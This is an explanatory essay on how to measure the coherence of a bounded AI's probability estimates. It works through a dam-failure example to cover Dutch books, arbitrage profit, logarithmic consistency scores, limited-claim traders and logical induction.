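# Which coherence standard to demand of the probabilities of a bounded AI

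## Why not simply require an AI's probabilities to obey the laws of probability?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Forecasters, insurers and doctors have long used credences, and people now get them from AI systems, often by asking how likely something is. The traditional test of a set of credences is whether it obeys the laws of probability. Many philosophers hold that rational credences must pass this test, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism.

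*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives three laws of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. A claim that cannot be false has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose an AI advising a dam's operator gives credence 0.02 to the dam failing by flood this year, 0.03 to its failing by earthquake, and 0.03 to its failing by either. The two causes exclude each other, so by the addition law the third number should be 0.05. A person can see this mistake without knowing anything about dams.

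For longer lists of claims, it helps to think in terms of worlds. A world is one logically possible assignment of true or false to all the claims under discussion. The dam example has three worlds, one where the dam fails by flood, one where it fails by earthquake, and one where it stands. Credences are coherent if we can give the worlds probabilities that sum to 1 such that the credence in each claim equals the total probability of the worlds where it is true. For the dam, the flood world must get 0.02 and the earthquake world 0.03, so "either" must get 0.05, and no assignment matches all three of the AI's numbers.

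Coherence depends only on how the probabilities relate to each other. Credences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 in the same three claims would be coherent, but an operator who believed them would evacuate the valley.

### Certainty about everything logic can settle

The third dam number can be corrected with one addition. Coherence is harder to achieve for claims whose truth is a matter of logic or calculation. A logical truth holds in every world, so however one spreads probability over the worlds, a coherent reasoner who has any credence in that truth must have credence 1. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* adds that if one claim entails another, credence in the second must be at least as high as credence in the first, however hard the entailment is to spot. Philosophers call these two requirements together logical omniscience.

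*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the same argument applies to its negation. Either way, a credence of 0.1 breaks the laws of probability, even though most people would sensibly offer it before looking the digit up. More generally, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states that a coherent distribution over the sentences of a theory such as standard arithmetic must give probability one to the output of any computation that eventually stops, even if running it would take far too much time or memory.

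Skipper and Bjerring's example of something beyond ordinary people was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That example is now dated. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof, made with the help of the AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026. So a mathematician who accepted the usual axioms and gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 in 2025 was incoherent, as was everyone else with a credence below 1, but it seems perverse to call that a lapse in reasoning.

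Some versions of Probabilism partly avoid this problem by allowing a reasoner to have no credence in a logical truth. They require only that if the reasoner does have a credence in it, that credence is 1. This helps little with an AI whose job is to answer whatever people ask.

### Why no bounded reasoner can comply

A bounded reasoner is a person or machine with limited time, memory and computing power. Such a reasoner might try to check its credences for coherence and fix any incoherence it finds. The checking problem, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether some probability distribution over possible worlds gives every claim on a list its assigned credence.

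Inconsistent probabilities are easy to detect in small cases. Finger imagines a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, but each gene is found in only 60% of patients. If every patient had at least two of the genes, the average number per patient would be at least 2. The actual average is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the hypothesis and the data cannot both be right.

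This example had eight combinations of genes. With n basic claims there can be 2ⁿ worlds, so 300 yes-or-no claims allow more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid listing them all, and Finger describes one that adds worlds a few at a time, as the calculation needs them. But no known method is fast on every list. Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a reasoner can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast general method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

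Finger bases the proof that checking coherence is NP-complete on 1988 work by Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou. If a list of k credences is coherent, some assignment of probabilities to at most k + 1 worlds reproduces it. Given those worlds and their probabilities, anyone can check the sums quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard. A list in which every credence is 1 is coherent exactly when some world makes all the claims true at once. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so any method for checking coherence would also solve satisfiability.

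In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow compares NP-complete problems to finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast solutions or none does. Most computer scientists believe that none does (in their notation, P ≠ NP), but as of early December 2026 nobody had published a proof either way. Fortnow also points out that even if P ≠ NP, software can still work well on the cases people care about. NP-completeness concerns the worst lists, and many lists, like the dam's, are trivial to check.

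The hardness result is also about checking credences, and producing coherent ones can be easy. For simple combinations of yes-or-no claims, a reasoner can pick any possible world and give credence 1 to whatever is true in it and 0 to the rest, which is coherent but useless. Producing coherent credences becomes hard again when the reasoner must respect rules and facts it has already accepted, because deciding whether any coherent credences give all of those a 1 is again the satisfiability problem.

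For claims in the language of arithmetic, even the useless trick fails, whether or not P equals NP. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider probabilities for every sentence of a language that contains arithmetic. If the probabilities must give 1 to all arithmetical truths, then a formula defining them within arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. They then relax the requirement, tying it to what the axioms prove instead of what is true. The relaxed probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, but no computer program can calculate them, however long it runs. So more hardware will let an AI keep its probabilities coherent over more sentences, but never over the whole language.

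### Does an impossible ideal still count for anything?

One reaction is to drop coherence altogether, on the grounds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do and no bounded reasoner can be fully coherent. A defender can answer that coherence only describes a perfectly rational reasoner and was never meant as a duty. But by that standard every actual person and every actual AI is irrational, which does not help someone choose between two systems.

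The philosopher Lyle Zynda took up this challenge, which he credits to Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996), he argues that an unreachable ideal can still matter, provided we can use it to rank imperfect attempts by how closely they approximate it. He compares such an ideal to a machinist's drawing that calls for a cylinder. No lathe has ever turned a perfect cylinder, but the machinist can still use the drawing to judge which of two parts is better, and the workshop has a reason to buy a better lathe.

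Many of Zynda's readers might say that they have no serious objection to the analogy as far as it goes, but that more work remains.

To justify asking an AI for more coherent credences, we need to define a measure of distance from coherence and then show that a reasoner gains money or accuracy by reducing that distance.

Other philosophers have proposed weaker standards, and Skipper and Bjerring review two of the best known. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that a reasoner need be coherent only over the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. But even a small stock of sentences combines into logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise, so no one could fully meet even this standard. Ian Hacking had proposed in 1967 that a reasoner should count as possible anything it does not know to be false. This is too easy to satisfy, because a reasoner that never notices even blatant contradictions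 would pass. A useful standard has to be less demanding than Garber's and stricter than Hacking's.

### Three families of standard

One family of standards is based on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the reasoner's own odds that loses the reasoner money in every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, who will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the reasoner spends $105 and gets back $100. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them, so a ban on all Dutch books again requires logical omniscience. As Garrabrant and colleagues note in their 2017 paper, a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. The weaker standard therefore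 limits the bookmaker too, in computing power or in how many claims it may bet on at once. How strict the standard is depends on that limit. If the bookmaker can see no more than the reasoner does, the standard is as lax as Hacking's.

Another family of standards measures distance from the truth rather than money. The Brier score is the squared gap between a credence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), summed or averaged over claims, so lower is better. A credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Credences are accuracy-dominated if a single alternative set of credences would score better whatever the facts turn out to be. Ruling out accuracy dominance entirely is as demanding as requiring coherence, so for a bounded reasoner it is more informative to measure how much accuracy it gives up compared with such an alternative.

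The last family compares credences with a track record. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the claims given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Forecasts can be calibrated without being coherent. If an AI gives 0.1 to each of a thousand claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7", about a hundred will be true, so the AI is calibrated, although coherence requires a probability of 0 or 1 for each claim. But calibration needs a record, and there will be very little of one for the dam.

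### Judging an AI and instructing it

Any of these standards can be used to judge an AI from outside or as a rule for the AI to follow, and one that works well for judging may work badly as a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms about how things ought to be from norms about what someone ought to do. "There ought to be no war" can be true even when starting one war is the only way to end several others. Likewise, it can be true that credences ought to be coherent without it being true that a person who hasn't noticed an incoherence ought to stop everything else to look for it.

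Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* describes a case in which obeying the laws of probability makes an agent's credences less accurate in expectation. Anna knows that a claim has an objective probability of 0.6, but a quirk of her mind keeps her credence in it at 0.8 or above. If her credence is 0.8, coherence requires a credence of 0.2 in the negation, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.28 on the negation. If she instead adopts the correct figure of 0.4, her expected score is 0.24, which is better because lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy, even though her two credences now add up to 1.2. An AI with one credence that training has skewed, and that it cannot correct, would be in the same position.

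Garrabrant and colleagues separate the two roles in their 2017 paper. They first state a criterion, that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner without limit, and then prove separately that a program meeting it exists. The criterion doesn't specify how the program works. The dam example shows the difference. An AI told to make its three numbers add up could either raise its credence in "either" to 0.05 or cut its credence in a flood from 0.02 to zero, and both repairs would pass a coherence check.

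## How is exploitability measured on a finite set of claims?

By de Finetti's theorem, credences are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) presents the theorem as a game. A reasoner posts a credence in each claim. A bettor then buys or sells any quantity of tickets that pay 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must trade at a price equal to its credence in that claim.

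One half of the proof is that coherent credences allow no Dutch book. If the credences are coherent, some distribution over the worlds matches them, and under that distribution each ticket's expected payout equals its price. Every collection of trades therefore has an expected profit of zero, whereas a Dutch book would have a positive expected profit.

The other half uses geometry. We can write each world as a row with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. For the dam, with the claims in the order flood, earthquake, either, the worlds are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Coherent credences are weighted averages of these rows, so they fill the triangle with those three corners. The AI's credences, (0.02, 0.03, 0.03), lie slightly off this triangle.

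Let q be an incoherent set of credences, and let c be the coherent set nearest to it in Euclidean distance. The bettor buys cᵢ − qᵢ tickets on each claim i, where a negative number means selling. In world w the profit is the sum of (cᵢ − qᵢ)(wᵢ − qᵢ), which equals the squared distance from q to c plus the sum of (cᵢ − qᵢ)(wᵢ − cᵢ). The second sum can't be negative, because otherwise a small step from c towards w would reach a coherent point nearer to q. So the profit in every world is at least the squared distance, which is positive.

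### From a yes-or-no test to a number

The theorem only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. The size of the bettor's profit says nothing more by itself, because a bettor who can make $2 at fixed prices can make $2 million by trading a million times as much. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore cap the total stake at 1 and look for the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. With bᵢ for the stake on claim i, this arbitrage profit is

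the maximum, over stakes with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the minimum, over worlds w, of b₁(w₁ − q₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − qₙ).

This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The goal is to maximize a number t, subject to the profit being at least t in every world. Each world adds one linear inequality.

For the dam, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on "either" for 0.01 and sells a third of a ticket on each separate cause for a total of about 0.0167. This leaves 0.02/3, or about 0.0067. If the dam stands, no ticket pays. If a flood or an earthquake destroys it, the bettor collects a third on "either" and pays out a third on that cause. The bettor therefore keeps the 0.0067 in every world, which is equivalent to $2 on tickets with a combined face value of $300.

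The dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, shows whether a better book could guarantee more. It finds the coherent credences closest to the stated ones, measuring distance by the largest gap on any single claim. The AI's figures for the two causes add up to 0.02 more than its figure for "either". Removing this excess means moving the three numbers by a total of at least 0.02, so at least one must move by 0.0067 or more. Moving each by that much gives 0.0133, 0.0233 and 0.0367, which are coherent. So no book on these claims can guarantee more than 0.0067.

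The two programs agree because of the minimax theorem from game theory. Suppose an opponent of the bettor chooses the world, and may choose it by lottery. If the bettor moves first, the lottery gives the opponent no advantage, since an average of profits is never below the smallest of them. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent commits to a lottery first. The bettor then knows each claim's probability under the lottery, and does best by putting the whole unit of stake on the claim where that probability differs most from the stated credence. The opponent therefore picks the lottery that makes this largest gap as small as possible. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the same argument and credits the equivalence to earlier work on measuring inconsistency.

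The dual also shows whether rounding could explain a result. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models for probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could move each number by at most 0.00005 and create at most that much arbitrage profit. The dam figures have two decimal places, and rounding coherent credences to two places could create a profit of up to 0.005. The profit in the dam example is 0.0067, so rounding alone can't explain the AI's mistake.

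### What the number depends on

"Per unit staked" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the sure loss by what one of the players puts at risk, which gives one rate for each player. In the dam book with whole tickets, the sure profit is 0.02. The AI stands to lose 0.02 and 0.03 on the tickets it buys and 0.97 on the ticket it sells, 1.02 in all. The bettor has 1.98 at risk. The AI loses 2.0% of its stake, and the bettor earns 1.0% on theirs. The arbitrage profit divides by all 3 units and is 0.67%.

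These rates can rank reasoners differently. In their 1999 paper, Schervish and colleagues consider three claims of which exactly one is true. Credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the bettor a rate of profit of 1/3, while credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 let the bettor reach 3/7 by ignoring the third claim. Both sets add up to 1.5 and give the same arbitrage profit, 0.167.

Capping the total stake also means that only the worst inconsistency counts. An AI that made the same mistake about ten unrelated dams would still have an arbitrage profit of 0.0067. If we instead capped each stake separately at 1, the profits would add up, to 0.02 for one dam and 0.20 for ten. Capping the total stake suits someone looking for an AI's worst error, while capping each stake suits someone interested in its total incoherence.

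Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding claims can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The profit is zero if the operator asks only about floods and earthquakes, and rises to 0.0067 if the operator also asks about "either". Suppose the operator then asks how likely the dam is to survive the year, and the AI answers 0.95. This answer is sensible and exactly fits the AI's probabilities for the separate causes, but it conflicts with the 0.03 for "either", so the profit rises to 0.01. Comparing two AIs is therefore fair only if both face the same claims. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that a tester should keep a language model in one role throughout, since it isn't clear that a model told to be a weather forecaster and then a novelist ought to give matching probabilities.

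If the arbitrage profit is zero, no other test of the same answers can find a breach of the probability laws. Calculating the profit also doesn't require knowing any outcomes, so the operator can run the test without waiting to see whether the dam fails.

### Betting against prices that move

An error of 0.02 yields the same arbitrage profit anywhere on the probability scale. This seems wrong for rare disasters. The dam figures put the chance of failure at either 3% or 5%, which is a big disagreement, but few people would care about the difference between 48% and 50%.

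*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1. It lets prices respond to trades instead of capping stakes. The reasoner's credences are the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer that pays traders for moving prices in the right direction. A trader who moves a claim's price from q to p earns ln p − ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false. The measure is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee.

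Their simplest example is a forecaster that gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same claim. Moving both prices to 0.555 earns the trader 0.095 whether the claim is true or false, and no other move guarantees as much. For a claim with credence q whose negation has credence r, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r) ).

On this measure, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, even though both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1 and allow the same arbitrage profit of 0.05.

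For the dam, the logarithmic measure is about 0.0026. Credences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.48 have the same addition error of 0.02 and the same arbitrage profit, but their logarithmic score is only about 0.0003, roughly an eighth as much. A dam operator would want this kind of sensitivity. However, Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent only if it scores 0.01 or more, a threshold they chose to match the pair 0.5 and 0.6, so the dam figures pass. Someone using the measure for rare disasters would need a much lower threshold.

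This measure is also a distance. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures the gap between stated and coherent credences by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra penalty, under logarithmic scoring, for forecasting q when the true probability is p. The score is the smallest total divergence over the claims that any coherent set of credences achieves. A theorem the paper takes from earlier work implies that a trader who moves the prices to that closest coherent set earns at least this total in every world. No trader can guarantee more, because if that set gave the true probabilities, no trader could expect to earn more than the total. The choice of distance affects which coherent credences are closest as well as the score. For "either", the closest coherent figure is 0.0367 by the largest-gap measure and about 0.0387 by this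 one.

### What if the AI never bets?

An AI that answers questions about a dam has no money and takes no bets. It could decline the three trades above if someone offered them. So it is fair to ask why a loss it will never suffer should count against it, and why losing money would mean its beliefs are faulty.

The argument has been open to this objection since it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned only in passing that someone with incoherent credences could have a book made against them. Philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant the remark to show.

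One reply, which the philosopher David Christensen gives in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, is that a Dutch book only reveals an inconsistency that is already there. Believing a claim P while disbelieving "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, and he suggests that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short in much the same way. We can see what is wrong with the beliefs without mentioning money, so it would be odd to need it for the degrees of confidence.

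The dam book can be read as showing that the AI has put two prices on the same thing, whether or not anybody trades. Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that de Finetti took a person's probability for a claim to be the value they place on a contract that pays one unit if the claim is true. A contract on "either" pays the same as a flood contract and an earthquake contract together, whichever world is actual, but the AI values the single contract at 0.03 and the pair at 0.05.

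I think this reply is mostly right, but it assumes that a pair of contracts is worth the sum of what each is worth alone. A critic can reject that assumption, which is close to the addition law that the argument was supposed to establish.

In practice, the people who act on an AI adviser's numbers do the betting. Suppose the operator wants $1 million of insurance and buys any policy that costs less than its expected payout according to the AI. The operator buys a flood policy for $19,000 and an earthquake policy for $29,000, because the AI's probabilities give them expected payouts of $20,000 and $30,000. The operator rejects a combined policy at $35,000, because the AI's probability for "either" gives it an expected payout of only $30,000. The operator therefore pays $48,000 for cover that was on sale for $35,000, even though no bettor set out to exploit the AI. This loss depends on the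 operator using all three numbers and judging each policy separately. An operator who uses only the number for "either" loses nothing through incoherence, though that number may still be wrong.

The game forces the AI to buy and sell at the same price, but Schervish and colleagues describe a relaxed version in which a reasoner posts a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, and can decline trades at prices in between. In Dragonevskiy's restatement, the reasoner avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of credences fits inside all its price ranges. By the dual, a margin of 0.0067 on either side of each dam figure is just enough. Arbitrage profit can therefore be interpreted without reference to money, as the smallest margin of error that would make the AI's answers consistent. But the right to decline trades also makes the standard easy to evade, because an AI that answers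 "somewhere between 0 and 1" to everything can never lose, even though its answers are useless to the operator.

### Bettors limited to a few claims

The linear program has one inequality for each world, so with hundreds of claims it can be too large to write out. Checking full coherence is also NP-complete. Dragonevskiy weakens the standard by limiting traders to books on at most k claims at a time. The paper proposes this weaker standard as a definition of how well a language model understands its words, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that interpretation.

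The tester starts with a fixed list of logical rules, each connecting at most k claims. With k = 2, the rules cover pairs, such as a claim and its negation or two wordings of one claim. With k = 3, they also cover triples, such as two claims and their conjunction. For every group of claims that a rule connects, the tester lists the possible combinations of true and false and solves the small linear program. The score is the largest profit from any group.

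For a fixed k this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of claims. 300 claims form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of true and false. A computer can easily go through all of these, but it could never list 2³⁰⁰ worlds.

A score of zero means that the credences are locally consistent. That is, for each group of claims, some probability distribution over the group's possible combinations matches the stated credences. The distributions for different groups need not come from a single distribution over worlds. The dam figures are locally consistent at k = 2. The probabilities of flood and earthquake add up to less than 1, and neither exceeds the probability of "either", so no book on two of the claims makes a sure profit. The error appears only at k = 3, when a book can cover all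 three claims.

Raising k never lowers the score, and once k reaches the total number of claims, the score equals the full arbitrage profit. Any smaller k can miss an arbitrage. Suppose eleven candidates are competing for one post and an AI gives each of them a 0.10 chance. Any ten of these credences add up to 1, which is coherent, so no book on ten or fewer candidates guarantees a profit. All eleven add up to 1.1, so a trader who sells the AI an equal share of a ticket on each candidate makes a sure profit of about 0.009 per unit staked.

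Limiting the number of claims does not limit what the trader knows. A trader who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π needs only one claim to exploit an AI that assigns probability 0.1 to that digit being 7. Dragonevskiy's traders can do this only if the list of rules determines the digit, so the strictness of the standard depends on the rules chosen for the list as well as on k. Logical induction instead limits the computing power of its traders, who act over time.

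## What does logical induction demand of a reasoner that is still computing?

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for a reasoner that keeps thinking. The standard applies to an endless sequence of credences, with a new set each day, and is based on a difference between two ways of losing bets. Losing to someone who has already calculated a digit of π seems a poor reason to criticise an AI that has had no time to calculate it. It would be more worrying if one simple betting strategy kept winning for years and the AI never adjusted.

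### A market in unproved sentences

Each day the reasoner gives a credence to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a deductive process proves theorems and adds them to a list. On day n the list might contain every theorem of standard arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read the list, but a good reasoner should also become confident of theorems before they appear on it.

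As in de Finetti's game, the reasoner must trade at its own credences, here in tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true. The traders are programs that each submit an order every day, which may depend on the whole history of the reasoner's prices. The time a trader takes on day n may grow with n, but only polynomially.

De Finetti's theorem depends on what a bettor's tickets are worth in every logically possible world, but a bounded reasoner can't yet tell which worlds are possible. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count a world as open on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes true all the theorems that the deductive process has listed by then. Some open worlds are impossible. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is not a 7, a world where it is a 7 can stay open until the listed theorems rule it out.

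Let Hₙ be everything a trader holds after day n, including cash or debt, and let W(Hₙ) be the value of those holdings in world W. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

{ W(Hₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is open on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, but its possible gains have no limit.

For example, suppose the reasoner gives "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day for $0.50. After day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it would lose in the open worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2. On day 10 a proof rules out those worlds. Each ticket is then worth $1 in every open world, so after n days the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars. The trader exploits the reasoner because it never risks losing more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit.

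A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "P or Q" but settle neither P nor Q. A trader that buys ten tickets on P at $0.20 each and ten on Q at $0.30 each spends $5. Once "P or Q" is on the list, those tickets are worth at least $10 in every open world.

A Dutch book guarantees the bettor a profit, and winning once is enough. A trader that exploits the reasoner, by contrast, may risk a fixed sum, but its possible gains must grow without bound. So a trader that takes a million dollars from the reasoner and then never wins again has not exploited it.

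The gains also count if they exist in only some of the open worlds. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence sinks towards 0 although the axioms can't refute the sentence, a trader could buy one ticket when the price falls below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total. Worlds where the sentence is true would stay open, and the total value of the tickets in those worlds would keep growing. So to avoid exploitation, the reasoner must keep its credence from sinking to 0, even though the trader might never collect any money.

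### A program that meets the standard

A sequence of credences is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, some computer program produces a logical inductor, and their proof describes the program.

The algorithm starts by listing all the traders. Nobody can tell in general whether a program will always finish in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops the program if it reaches the limit.

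Some of these traders would run up unlimited debts. The program therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could take it over budget in some open world. It then merges all the copies into one firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the reasoner, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the rest.

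The last step is to set prices that the firm can't exploit. On day n, the program looks at the order the firm is about to send, which is a formula for how much the firm would buy or sell at any given prices. It then searches for prices at which the order would earn at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's total earnings therefore can't exceed $1, so neither the firm nor any trader exploits the reasoner.

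Such prices exist because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, which the map doesn't move. Here the map raises the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the firm wants to buy and lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the firm buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, and neither trade can make a profit. The program tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

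The theorem requires the firm's orders to be continuous, so Garrabrant and colleagues require this of every trader. A tiny change in price then can't make a trader jump from buying to selling. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. Traders should buy it below $0.50, where it is true, and sell it at $0.50 or more, where it is false. If they switched abruptly at $0.50, the market could not settle at any price. Continuous traders have to taper off their buying before they start selling, so at some price in between they want to do neither.

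### Far-out digits of π

The claims "the A(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where A is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, are each quick to write down but, for large n, hopeless to check by day n. In the usual version of A, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1, provided that the digits look random to the traders. The digits look random in this sense if one claim in ten is true in any infinite selection of these claims that a trader could make, even using the inductor's own prices.

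Suppose the credence instead kept dipping to 0.06 or below. A trader could buy one ticket at a dip, wait however long the deductive process takes to settle the claim, and then buy another at the next dip. In the long run, one in ten of its tickets pays, so after 1,000 tickets it has spent at most $60 and collected about $100. It never has more than 6 cents at stake on an unsettled claim, and an unlucky start loses it only a finite amount, while its profit keeps growing by at least about $40 per thousand tickets. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner, so the reasoner isn't a logical inductor. If the credence kept rising well above 0.1, a similar trader could profit by selling.

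This trader has no information about any particular digit. It also doesn't need to calculate that 0.06 is too low, because the list of traders includes one for every possible threshold, and some of those thresholds will work.

The credence in each separate claim still moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles it.

### Learning before the proofs arrive

The same trader shows how a logical inductor becomes confident in sentences before the deductive process proves them. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless list of sentences that are all provable, but only by very long proofs. Every ticket on these sentences eventually pays, so by the same argument, the credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

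Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. A logical inductor comes to expect one of these outputs on input n by day n, even if running the program would take far longer. Its credences in the three outputs also come to sum to nearly 1 before it can tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

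The credence in any one sentence also settles down over time. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy a ticket at $0.40, sell it at $0.60, and wait for the next swing. After 1,000 swings it would have made $200 without ever risking more than $0.40. Holding at most one ticket matters because a trader that bought ten tickets, then a hundred, then a thousand might profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the reasoner.

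Once credences have settled, they must be coherent. If they broke the addition law by 0.02, as the dam figures did, a trader could make 2 cents a day forever by repeating the three-ticket book from that example.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. Mercier and colleagues construct a coherent set of credences over arithmetic that a program can approach by repeatedly revising its guesses. But those credences are all 0 or 1, even for sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove. A logical inductor avoids this unfounded certainty in the limit, and it must also learn patterns while it is still computing.

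### Calibration and trust in later credences

A logical inductor is calibrated in a qualified sense. Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of decidable claims, and the inductor gives infinitely many of them credences near 0.8. If the proportion of true claims among those given credences near 0.8 converges, it converges to a value near 0.8.

The proportion of true claims among those given the same credence need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A credence of 0.5 in each claim is sensible, and a logical inductor learns to assign it. But after a large block comes out true, nearly all the claims given 0.5 so far are true. A tester who looked only at the record of credences and outcomes would conclude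 that the reasoner was badly calibrated.

The guarantee is stronger when feedback is quick. If a polynomial-time program can determine whether each claim in a list is true before the reasoner has to judge the next one, the reasoner's average error on the list goes to zero. Error here is credence minus outcome, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later credences. If it supposes that its credence in a claim will exceed 0.95 on a given later day, its credence in the claim under that supposition is at least about 0.95. Its credence today is also close to the credence it expects, on average, to have later.

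This holds even for sentences about the reasoner's own credences. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it on day n is below 0.8. As n grows, the reasoner's credence in that day's sentence gets so close to 0.8 that no trader can reliably tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is fairly strong, because they did not design for those ten. But the algorithm has several of them only in the long run, and the earlier writers might not have accepted that.

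### How long is the long run?

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its credences on any finite number of days, because a trader can win only a finite amount on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every credence to 0 on day 23.

If you replace a logical inductor's answers from its first days with any finite record of an AI's answers, however foolish, the result is still a logical inductor. So no finite record can show whether an AI meets the standard. A dam operator who wants to judge an AI this year needs something like arbitrage profit, which scores the answers the AI has already given.

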